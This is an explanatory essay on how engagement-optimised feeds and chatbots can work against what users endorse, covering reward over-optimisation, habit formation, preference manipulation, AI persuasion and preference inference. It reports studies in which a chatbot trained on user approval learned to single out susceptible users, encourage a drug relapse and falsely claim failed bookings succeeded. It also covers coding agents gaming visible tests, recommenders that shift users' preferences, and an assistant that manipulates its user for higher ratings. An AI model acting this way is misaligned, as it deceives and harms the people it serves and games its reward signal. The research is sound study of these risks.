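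Later work gives more reason for concern about larger policies. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using language models as judges. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies did better throughout. With judges that reasoned before the verdict, the largest policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for the next largest. The two smallest were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. Whether larger policies declined sooner therefore depended on the judge.

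Raychev and colleagues also found that the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, yet the policies trained with them had a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Similarly, an engagement predictor can be accurate on videos people have already uploaded and still be a poor guide to videos generated to score well on it.

Evidence from programming suggests that greater capability can both narrow and widen the gap between what is measured and what is intended within one task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a written specification and visible tests, then checked their programs with hidden tests that combined the same features. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a better grasp of the specification's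 intent, though some of the gap may reflect lack of skill rather than gaming. Letting agents search for longer did not remove the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse. A feed trained only on watch time has no specification to understand, so longer search would still have its effect, without the benefit of better understanding.

Weak systems have their own failings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more on crude features such as answer length. By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size in one coding environment, much like the sudden changes Pan and colleagues saw. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) goes further and calls the problem a structural consequence of giving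 capable models proxy objectives. A more cautious review of this literature, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), accepts that models can do these things but says it is still an open question whether they would under natural conditions.

Data can limit an optimiser too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of either the optimisation effort or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once data is the limit, further optimisation gains nothing and may do harm. Taken at face value, the formula implies that a billion comparisons would support only about a third more improvement than a hundred thousand, so the abundance of clicks may help feeds less than one would expect.

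All these experiments measure how far a system departs from a chosen standard, and for language models the standard is usually another model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the preferences people express and what they intend. For a feed, that mismatch is the gap between what viewers choose and what they endorse on reflection. A feed that predicted watch time perfectly would show no over-optimisation by their measure, but it could still keep a viewer up until one in the morning.

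### What happens to content made for a score

The story-writing experiment comes fairly close to generating content for engagement. Raychev and colleagues used a reference judge trained on Reddit votes, which matched the votes on 79% of story pairs it hadn't been trained on. At one policy's peak rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The judge compared stories in pairs, so the repeated opening did little to lower the policy's rating, but a reader who met it in every story would soon be sick of it. This failure differs from a superstimulus because the optimisation raised the judge's ratings while probably making the stories less appealing to a regular audience.

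Experiments that optimise a generator for real clicks or watch time, and then ask the same people whether they were satisfied, are hard to find. Research on advertising often uses simulated users instead, and these simulations can assume that people are satisfied with what they click. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) builds a simulated user that reports a satisfaction score from 1 to 4 along with its clicks. Under its instructions, a click normally implies a score of at least 3, and any exception, such as an accidental tap, needs an explanation. A test of clickbait on this simulator would therefore mostly report satisfied users, even if real users regretted clicking.

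*GEM-Bench* (2025), a test for chatbot answers that contain adverts, scores satisfaction and engagement separately. The satisfaction measures include accuracy, naturalness and trust, and the engagement measures include whether a user would notice the advert and click on it. But language models assign these scores, using criteria drawn from earlier studies of real users, so the scores would miss any user regret that the models don't predict.

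Clicks can be only weakly related to how satisfied people say they are. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) tested ways of predicting people's satisfaction with the AI-written summaries above search results. A rule based on clicks and reworded searches had a correlation of only about 0.18 with users' reported satisfaction. Web search is a special case, since a good summary can remove the reason to click. In the selection model, because the correlation is positive, stronger search for content that scores well on such a signal would still help people a little, but they would miss most of the possible benefit.

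### Would people simply leave?

The main objection to this mechanism is that people stop using products they regret using. If they do, an app that makes its content too hard to stop consuming will lose users, and any company that counts its users will notice.

The two-selves model allows viewers to quit, but this protects them less than one might hope. A platform that maximises session length will raise moreishness until the viewer is barely willing to open the app. In the worked case, that happens at *p* = 10/11, or about 0.91, where sessions last 30 minutes and the net value is zero. The option to quit ensures that the viewer is no worse off with the app than without it, but the viewer still loses the 10 units of value that the same clips would have delivered with no moreishness.

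Differences between people strengthen the objection. Suppose half the users are like our viewer and the other half are busier, so their time is worth 1.2 a minute instead of 1. The busier group leaves once the overrun passes 5 minutes. If the platform measures only the session length of people who still open the app, it will extend sessions to 30 minutes and lose the busier group. If it measures all users' total minutes, it will stop at 25, because going further would lose half its users. At 25 minutes, the busier group gets no net value, but the first group keeps a net value of 5. People who are quick to quit therefore protect those who aren't, provided that the company measures total minutes and both groups see the same feed. A system that personalises well enough could remove this protection by making each group's feed as moreish as that group will tolerate.

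Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the same comparison to diagnose a platform. If fewer people open the app but the remaining users have longer sessions, that points to what they call junk food, while growth in both points to salad. The model would also explain why some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts. In the model, a person's use can rise steadily and then fall to zero, as in the last row of the table. A survey of regret could mislead a platform here, because someone who avoids the app has no regretted minutes to report.

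Quitting works even this well only if people can foresee how a session will go. Suppose the viewer thinks *p* is 0.8 when an upgrade has raised it to 0.95. They expect 24 minutes with a net value of 6, and get 39 minutes with a net value of −9. Experience should correct the mistake, but perhaps slowly if the feed keeps improving. People can also start a session without deciding to, for example when a friend sends them a clip. These points are theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues present no field data on how often regret leads people to quit.

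Their model also treats sessions as independent, so watching for three hours tonight doesn't make the viewer more likely to open the app tomorrow or less able to close it. If use builds habits, as the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests, people may keep returning to an app well after they would have judged it worth quitting.

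## Forming habits and changing what people want

Even if next year's clips are no more tempting than this year's, the viewer could still watch more of them. By then, the viewer may open the app as soon as they get into bed, without deciding to, and may have stopped caring about being asleep by eleven. Both changes build up over weeks or months, so a test that compares one clip with another wouldn't detect them.

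### How habit levers work

A *habit lever* is a design feature that gets people to keep using a product without deciding to each time. Most habits start with a cue, which might come from the app, such as a notification at half past ten, or from the viewer's own routine, such as plugging in the phone beside the bed. If the viewer opens the app after the cue often enough, the cue begins to prompt the action by itself. The viewer may then keep opening the app even after the clips stop being much fun.

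Unpredictable rewards make a habit harder to break. In the 1950s, the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner fed pigeons after a varying number of pecks. The birds pecked quickly and steadily, and kept pecking long after the food stopped coming. A video feed rewards people on a similar schedule, because many clips are forgettable and viewers don't know which swipe will bring a good one. A feed can reward people this way even if nobody intended it to.

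Other techniques remove the points where people would naturally stop, such as the closing credits of a television episode or the last page of a newspaper. With autoplay or endless scrolling, people continue unless they decide to stop.

A small calculation shows how much repetition can matter. Suppose a notification adds *a* minutes of use each day, and every extra minute today leads to *k* extra minutes tomorrow. The daily total then climbs towards:

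extra use = a / (1 − k)

If the notification adds 10 minutes, use settles at 20 extra minutes a day when *k* is 0.5 and 50 when *k* is 0.8. The increase on the first day is 10 minutes in both cases, so optimising only one day's use would not favour the more habit-forming design.

The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that real apps have some carry-over of this kind. But it didn't vary notifications, autoplay or the unpredictability of rewards, so it doesn't show how much each contributes to it.

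The same techniques can serve goals that people endorse. Someone learning Spanish might set a daily reminder because they don't trust themselves to choose to practice each evening.

### Planning ahead and remembering the user

Companies have traditionally designed recommenders to give users what they want now. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards optimising for long-term engagement instead. Companies typically do this with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps.

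Such a system could learn to reduce viewing tonight to increase it next week. It might interrupt a series just before the ending, or hold back notifications until the one hour when the viewer reliably responds. Both tactics are easier when the system remembers the individual. A chatbot that remembers a worrying hospital appointment can ask about it the next morning, which could be kind and also cue the person to use the chatbot again.

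Planning further ahead can also protect people. Clickbait gets clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system that plans far enough ahead will avoid it. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning. But longer planning only protects people from harms that eventually reduce engagement. A habit raises engagement even if the viewer regrets it, so a system that plans further ahead is more likely to encourage it.

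### A recommender that moves its users

A system that plans ahead may also learn to raise its score by moving people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with simulated users. In their simulation, each user's preferences and each item have a direction on a circle, and the closer the two directions, the more engagement the item produces. At each step the recommender offers a selection and the user picks an item. The user's preferences then drift towards ones that the expected offerings would satisfy more easily. Users in some parts of the circle also choose more predictably, so the recommender can get more engagement by moving users there.

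A recommender that planned ahead made users' preferences converge on one point. One that maximised engagement one step at a time pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The researchers then scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and the "natural" ones they would have developed with a recommender that picked at random.

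| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By starting preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column shows engagement, the only one of these measures that a company would normally track. Planning ahead looks like a clear improvement on that measure, but it eliminates all the value that the short-sighted system delivered, as judged by the preferences users started with.

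The lower two rows come from systems with a different objective, which gave equal weight to all three standards and so penalised moving people away from the other two. With that objective, planning ahead raised the scores in the last two columns instead of lowering them, so whether the added capability helped or hurt users depended on the objective. This result partly reflects the setup, since the penalised systems trained on the scores that the table reports. The penalty also reduced the planning system's engagement by about 30%. The researchers call this reduction slight, but a company that sells advertising might consider it large.

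Nobody can observe preferences directly on a real service, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and predict how a new recommender would change them. The model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's score. In one comparison it estimated a combined score of 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36.

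These results show that the incentive can exist, but not that it operates on any current feed. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a planning system would act on it. Their random recommender also only roughly approximates how preferences change naturally. Ideally, they would have compared against a user who could take in all the available content and fully control how their own preferences developed, but a year of random clips would also influence a person's preferences.

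### When a system can change its own score

The 2024 work by Carroll and colleagues states the problem in general terms. Researchers usually model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward for each step. The reward rule stays fixed. The new model adds a variable θ (theta), which stands for everything about the person that affects how they judge an outcome, including their preferences, beliefs and mood. The AI's action *a* in a situation *s* can change both the situation and the person:

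probability of (next s, next θ), given (s, θ, a)

Each version of the person, θ, has its own reward rule, R_θ, so the model leaves open which version should judge a given step. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no way of acting is best by the standards of every version the person could become.

In their example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. At first, Bob would rate being shown one at −100. Once converted, he would rate each further video at +100. Suppose that showing him nothing scores zero. A recommender that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them gets −100 on the first step and +100 on every later one, so its total is zero after two steps and 100 after three. If it plans at least three steps ahead, it therefore scores higher by converting him than by showing him nothing.

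Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of preferences, where the system can move a person from one to the other and the person can't return. If the best long-run average score is higher after the move than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will move the person, however strongly they would have objected beforehand. Over enough later steps, the higher score outweighs any one-time loss.

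They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly have this objective, because the training counts each click as evidence of what the user wants at that moment. But a real system would have to discover a way of changing people that increases its reward, and a long chain of cause and effect is hard to learn from noisy data. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon, though it still allows quick tricks such as clickbait.

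### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Pressing a thumbs-up button is a deliberate judgement, so it seems a better guide to what people want than a click. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a language model trains on such judgements and can win some users' approval by harmful means. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Over repeated rounds, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

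In one setting, users told the chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as start using drugs again, and approved if it supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, a flight-booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

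It would be unrealistic for every user to reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers added users who gave sensible ratings. Each simulated user had a short background description. The descriptions made susceptible users, whose approval the model could win by harmful means, seem gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and made the others seem independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible.

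Averages can hide this kind of treatment. If an update makes each conversation worth 0.3 points more to 98% of users and 10 points less to the other 2%, the average rises by about 0.09, so the update would win an A/B test that compares averages. Standard tests may miss the harm too. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on published tests for flattery and toxic language.

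Williams and colleagues only partly succeeded in preventing the harm. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little in the drug-use setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

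The experiment involved no real users, and the researchers admit that some of their settings are unrealistic. They argue that the findings matter as long as a small minority of real people would give feedback of this kind. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, but the study doesn't establish whether greater capability makes it worse. It also doesn't confirm the worry about long-term planning. Training over as many as ten steps didn't produce significantly more harm than training over one or two, apparently because the longer training was unstable.

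### Persuasion as a measure of the capability

Whether AI could change what real people want depends partly on how well it can persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model for about nine minutes.

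Larger models persuaded people more, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adding about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. But differences between commercial models depended more on how developers trained them after the initial stage than on their size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points even though they were thought to be the same size.

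The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Models told to focus on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive.

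Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which counts against the idea that influencing people depends mainly on knowing them well. However, the models had only people's demographic details, political leanings and stated reasons for an opinion. A system with a year of somebody's late-night viewing history would have different information, and it could try to influence them many times.

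Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. These included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. It kept a 4.1-point lead after the debaters had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Its advantage seems to come largely from how many factual claims it can make in a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed down.

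The effect extended to behaviour, at least briefly. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, talking with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect of these single conversations wore off within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to give. The researchers suggest that real-world effects may depend on how often people talk to AI, and people may talk to an app or assistant every day rather than once, as in these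 experiments.

Neither study measured habits. Both paid people to take part, so the results can't show whether anyone would return to such conversations unprompted. Neither study assessed whether participants were better off or would endorse on reflection how their minds had changed. Changing someone's view of a tax policy is also different from changing how much they care about sleep.

The accuracy findings do matter for reflective preferences, which require informed thought. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the newer GPT-4o version's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 2026 experiments, whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Someone could leave such a conversation feeling better informed and sincerely endorse a new opinion based on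 errors.

### When the gap closes because the person has changed

After a year with the app, the viewer might say, after careful thought, that they would rather watch until one than be asleep by eleven. The gap between what they choose and what they endorse would then have closed. They may have discovered a real love of short films and found a job that starts at noon, or the app may have gradually led them to stop caring about their health.

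Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical case in which an AI assistant changes what its user wants. Alice asks the assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Its training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, content and approving of the assistant's influence, an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

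The ratings alone don't show whether a change like this is an improvement. Carroll and colleagues note that the mathematics of their example also fits stories in which the influence seems desirable. For instance, the same ratings could describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, and the system would then seem like a good teacher. They compare eight objectives for a system that can change the person it serves. The table applies each to Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy videos, and assumes that the system plans several steps ahead unless the objective rules that out.

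| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each moment | The system converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob at the end | The system converts him | Ignores every earlier self |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start | It leaves him alone | Locks in early views, even bad ones |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have become without the system | It leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
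| Constrained real-time | Bob at each moment, but the system may not alter how he changes | It leaves him alone | May permit almost no action |
| Myopic | Bob now, one step at a time | It leaves him alone | Allows clickbait and gives up useful planning |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of Bob, all of whom must do at least as well as with no system | It leaves him alone | May permit no action at all |

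Serving a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he no longer wanted to be a poet.

Judging the evenings by the viewer's reflective preferences is a version of the privileged objective. It avoids counting whatever the app has trained them to say. But it doesn't settle whether the reflecting should be done by the viewer as they were when they downloaded the app or as they are after a year of using it. If both are well informed and calm but still disagree, the standard gives two answers. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed balancing the preferences of past, present and future selves, but that still requires deciding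 how much weight each should get.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the last objective in the table would often favor doing nothing, and that systems people use every day will influence them anyway. They propose limits on how a system may change someone. One, inner coherence, caps the total conflict over time between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how strongly the person, looking back at the end, would have preferred things to go differently.

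Alice could pass both tests. She no longer cares about her health, so her wants and values don't conflict, and at the end she approves of everything that happened. The endorsement test relies on the final self's approval, so it has the same weakness as the final-reward objective. Kanwal and Tran also want changes in values to be based on sound beliefs and free of manipulation, and an objection to a case like Alice's would have to depend mainly on those requirements.

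Many philosophers consider how a preference came about as well as whether the person endorses it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. The fox adjusts its preference to what it can get, without learning anything about grapes. Elster suggests that such preferences tend to reverse when the missing option becomes available again, while preferences acquired by learning tend to last. If the viewer slept well for a month and then wanted to keep doing so, their earlier claim not to care about sleep would look like the fox's claim about the grapes.

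Researchers could test for this by giving randomly chosen users a long break from an app and then asking what they want from it. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment before the 2018 American elections in which losing access to Facebook reduced political polarisation and increased people's reported well-being. But a break isn't a neutral test, since someone may miss an app badly without having been wrong to value it. It would also help to tell people exactly how the system had influenced them and ask whether they still endorsed the result. A keen pianist who learns exactly how their teacher kept them practising will usually still be glad of it. Alice might feel differently if she learned that her assistant had soothed her worries because that earned it higher ratings.

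## Understanding what people say they want

After a year, the viewer's app has a complete record of what they watched and when, but it doesn't show which evenings they were glad of. Better predictions of what they will watch next won't supply that information. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) give that name to cases like this, where the goal depends on a mental state that the system must infer from behaviour because the data doesn't record it.

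They compare behavioural data to sonar. Sonar measures how long a sound takes to return, and converting that time into a distance requires physics, including how temperature, pressure and salt affect the speed of sound in water. Collecting more echoes doesn't remove that need. Similarly, inferring preferences from clicks requires a theory of what leads people to click.

Suppose two people watch the same clips for the same two hours every night. On reflection, one would endorse all of that viewing and the other only the first half hour. A system that predicts both of them perfectly will give them identical feeds. Changing the weights in the ranking formula doesn't help if every term in it predicts behaviour, because each term has the same value for both people.

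Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook in which this seems to have mattered. Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than those by friends of the user's own race, even after the auditors controlled for how much the content interested the user. In India, the same thing happened between Hindus and Muslims. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups' posts about equally.

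The proposed explanation is that people scroll quickly, and that they favour people like themselves when they choose quickly. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, didn't show the pattern. In a laboratory experiment with a mock recommender, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The explanation is plausible, although the two Facebook tools differ in other ways, and some people may have been unwilling to admit a preference for their own group.

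Designers can make progress without solving the whole problem. Eye-tracking studies showed that people click on high-ranked search results even when lower ones answer the question better, and engineers improved search rankings by allowing for this. A company can also survey a small sample of users, learn which behaviour tends to accompany regret, and adjust the feeds of similar users, though someone whose wishes are unusual for their group will still get the wrong feed.

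### Inferring value from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) try to infer what users value without asking them. They assume that a session users valued will keep bringing them back for a long time, while one that was merely tempting will do so only briefly.

They model visits with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, much as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks. If τ is the time since a past session, then:

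visit rate = μ + the sum, over past sessions, of α₁β₁e^(−β₁τ) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂τ)

Here μ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway. Each session directly triggers an average of α₁ extra visits because it was moreish and α₂ because it was valuable. These two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and the model assumes that the moreish effect fades faster.

The timing of return visits can separate the two. For example, a moreish session might have α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a valuable session α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. Each triggers half an extra visit on average, so we can't tell them apart by counting return visits. But if we measure time in days and use the decay rates from most of the paper's simulations (β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1), only 9% of the moreish session's extra visits come more than a day later, compared with 30% of the valuable session's.

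Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data on visits reveals both what a person values and what they merely find moreish. In their simulations, ranking items by estimated value gave users the highest value available. Ranking by engagement, which they assumed to be the sum of moreishness and value, gave about half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly.

The method has not been tested on real users, and some of its conditions look hard to meet. The proof requires that a session's content not depend on the timing of earlier visits, but real feeds adapt to each visit. One of the experiments used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would need 140 years to produce that many, although a company could pool data from similar people.

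Habit is a bigger problem. When the moreish effect lasts as long as the valuable one, estimates of what the user values become very inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model, but the phone experiment described earlier suggests that habits also fade slowly. A system of this kind could therefore mistake a viewer's nightly habit for lasting value.

### What language adds

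Inferring what people want from their behaviour is also hard to compute. *MindZero* (2026) treats it as weighing every possible combination of beliefs and goals by how well it explains what the person did. There are infinitely many combinations, and testing each one means working out how someone with those beliefs and goals would plan. A single sentence from the person can rule out most of these combinations.

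Every's *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin* (2025) uses a story about a diner to argue for letting people say what they want in words. A customer orders an egg-white omelette, but the waiter brings cake because he saw the customer looking at it, much as a feed chooses posts based on clicks.

People can tell a system about a goal that their past behaviour has never shown. If the viewer has never watched a physics lecture on the app, their history gives the system little reason to suggest one, but they can ask for one.

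People can also attach conditions to their requests. The viewer might ask for "no politics after eight" despite having watched politics at nine every evening for a year. Another year of such logs would only strengthen a behaviour-based system's mistaken inference that the viewer wants politics at nine.

The reason for a request shows how far it should extend. If the viewer asks to avoid hospital dramas because their father is ill, they probably don't want to see a charity appeal for a hospice either, which a filter for hospital dramas would let through.

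Finally, a language model can judge items that nobody has watched yet. It can compare a new clip's transcript with the user's request, as in Carroll and colleagues' CTRL-Rec method. A predictor trained only on behaviour needs a record of how people responded to similar items.

A conversation can go further than a request, because the system can ask questions and explain the options. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that algorithms should help people reach the decision they would make after carefully considering the information available at the time. If D is what a person chooses and D* is that considered decision, the error is:

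ε = D − D*

A viewer who watches for 150 minutes but would endorse 30 has an error of +120 minutes. Trusting revealed preferences means assuming that this error is close to zero. Nudging people, such as by enrolling workers in a pension by default, means assuming that nearly everyone errs in the same direction. Recommender designers usually assume that errors average out to zero once the system accounts for the person and the situation. None of these approaches allows for people who both make mistakes and want different things.

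Their model for a better approach is Save More Tomorrow, a retirement scheme in which workers could talk to a financial consultant, who asked how much they were willing to save before recommending anything. Of 315 employees approached, 286 wanted the help. Among those who met the consultant, 28% raised their savings immediately, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise and 16% chose no increase. A single default could not have matched all three choices. The consultant was human, though, so the scheme shows the value of a conversation but not what a language model would achieve.

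Explaining the options can also correct a false impression of what people want. In New York City, 47% of people summoned to court for low-level offences failed to appear. Redesigning the confusing form cut that figure by 7 percentage points, so some of them had apparently misunderstood what they had to do, rather than preferring to skip court. Ludwig and colleagues show that a language model can now produce a clear version of the form in seconds.

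They also propose a way to check whether a system is bringing people closer to their considered decisions. A company would give a small random sample of users further information and suggestions, and see how many changed their minds. People who had already reached a considered decision should change it less often. But the suggestions would have to be fair, since a persuasive enough model could change the minds of people who had already thought carefully.

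### Understanding a value and pursuing it

AI theorists used to illustrate the danger of badly specified goals with stories about wishes. In one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a man asks for his mother to be far away from a burning building, and the wish-granting device throws her out. Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models have weakened the case for this kind of fear.

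Barnett separates writing down what people value from making an AI pursue it. He argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made the first much easier. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. It also generally did what users meant, even when their words allowed a harmful literal reading. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that earlier theorists expected advanced AI to be unable to understand them.

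In the discussion of Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to struggle to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the hard part is shaping what the AI prefers, and the complexity of human values makes that harder because developers have to get so many details right. Another critic pointed out that a short program could phone a random person and ask what was good, and that nobody would count this as progress on alignment.

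Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the phone would be too slow and know too little about the decision, while developers could build a language model into the system. This reply works better against the phone comparison than against Yudkowsky's argument, because a system can contain an accurate model of human values without acting on it.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a more recent example. Elon Musk's company xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This counts against relying on plain-English instructions, although Barnett claimed only that models usually follow them as intended.

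The dispute is simpler for a feed in which a language model only scores clips against a request. The company can put the scores into the ranking formula and choose their weight, so nobody has to make the model care about the viewer. Barnett's optimism fits such a feed better than it fits a superintelligence. It fits less well if the model also acts on its own, for example by deciding when to send a notification.

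A commenter replying to Barnett asked whether models' good behaviour would survive much stronger optimisation, and that question does apply to feeds. A language model's judgement of whether a clip suits the viewer is another imperfect measure, and Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment showed how a generator can exploit a judge. Choosing among existing clips puts less pressure on the judge than making new clips to score well with it.

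### Is comprehension already good enough?

Tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want, suggest that models' comprehension has improved unevenly. *SimpleToM* (2024) asks models about characters in short stories. In one story, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside. The model has to say whether the shopper knows about the mould, and then whether they will pay for the can or report the mould.

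GPT-3.5 correctly answered only 36.5% of the questions about what characters knew, which is worse than guessing. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B, both fairly small models, scored about 88%. But accuracy dropped by at least 30% when the models had to predict what the character would do, even for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Newer models may have closed some of the gap.

Understanding a request improves a feed only if the model uses that understanding to rank items. A model might correctly infer that someone who writes "help me relax before bed" wants to sleep soon, but still rank a gripping thriller first.

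Some apparent failures to understand people may be failures to keep track of events. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that most of the remaining errors on such tests come from losing track of what has happened in the story. When the researchers supplied a reliable record of events, the models had much less difficulty with beliefs than earlier results had suggested. An app could supply a similar record, including the time, the clips already watched and the requests still in force, so better software around the model might help as much as a more capable model.

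These tests have right answers and fictional characters, so they don't show how well a model can pick videos for a real person. Even small models may already understand clear requests well enough. General capability probably matters more for handling vague or conflicting requests and for guessing what somebody left out. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that in programming, stronger models followed the intent of a written specification more closely.

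The worked selection model gives a rough estimate of the remaining gain from better comprehension. In its hostile case, with a weight of 1 on the request, halving the system's error in reading the request brings about two-thirds of the benefit of perfect comprehension. With the error halved, doubling the weight would double the delivered value. Better comprehension may also be unable to remove part of the error, because people often find it hard to put what they want into words.

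### The same understanding can serve either objective

Suppose the viewer writes, "Please don't show me true crime after ten, because once I start a series I can't stop." A system designed to help them get to bed would hide true crime after ten, but one designed to maximise watch time would learn from the same request to show it then.

The method of Agarwal and colleagues has the same double use. It estimates both what a person values and what they find moreish, so a company could rank by either. The researchers warn that one way to raise the number of daily users would be to make every session more engaging, so that impulse keeps bringing people back. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained likewise used descriptions of its users to single out the susceptible ones.

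This objection seems right, but it doesn't follow that understanding what people say helps both objectives equally. Companies already learn a lot from clicks about what tempts people, so language should add more to their knowledge of what people would endorse than of what tempts them.

In the selection model's hostile case, messages that only improve the system's predictions of engagement slightly reduce the delivered value. If the messages also let the system distinguish temptation from value, and the company removes temptation from the score, the delivered value with a thousand options rises from −0.94 to 3.24, the best available. The small benefit of tailoring in the persuasion experiments gives this reply some support.

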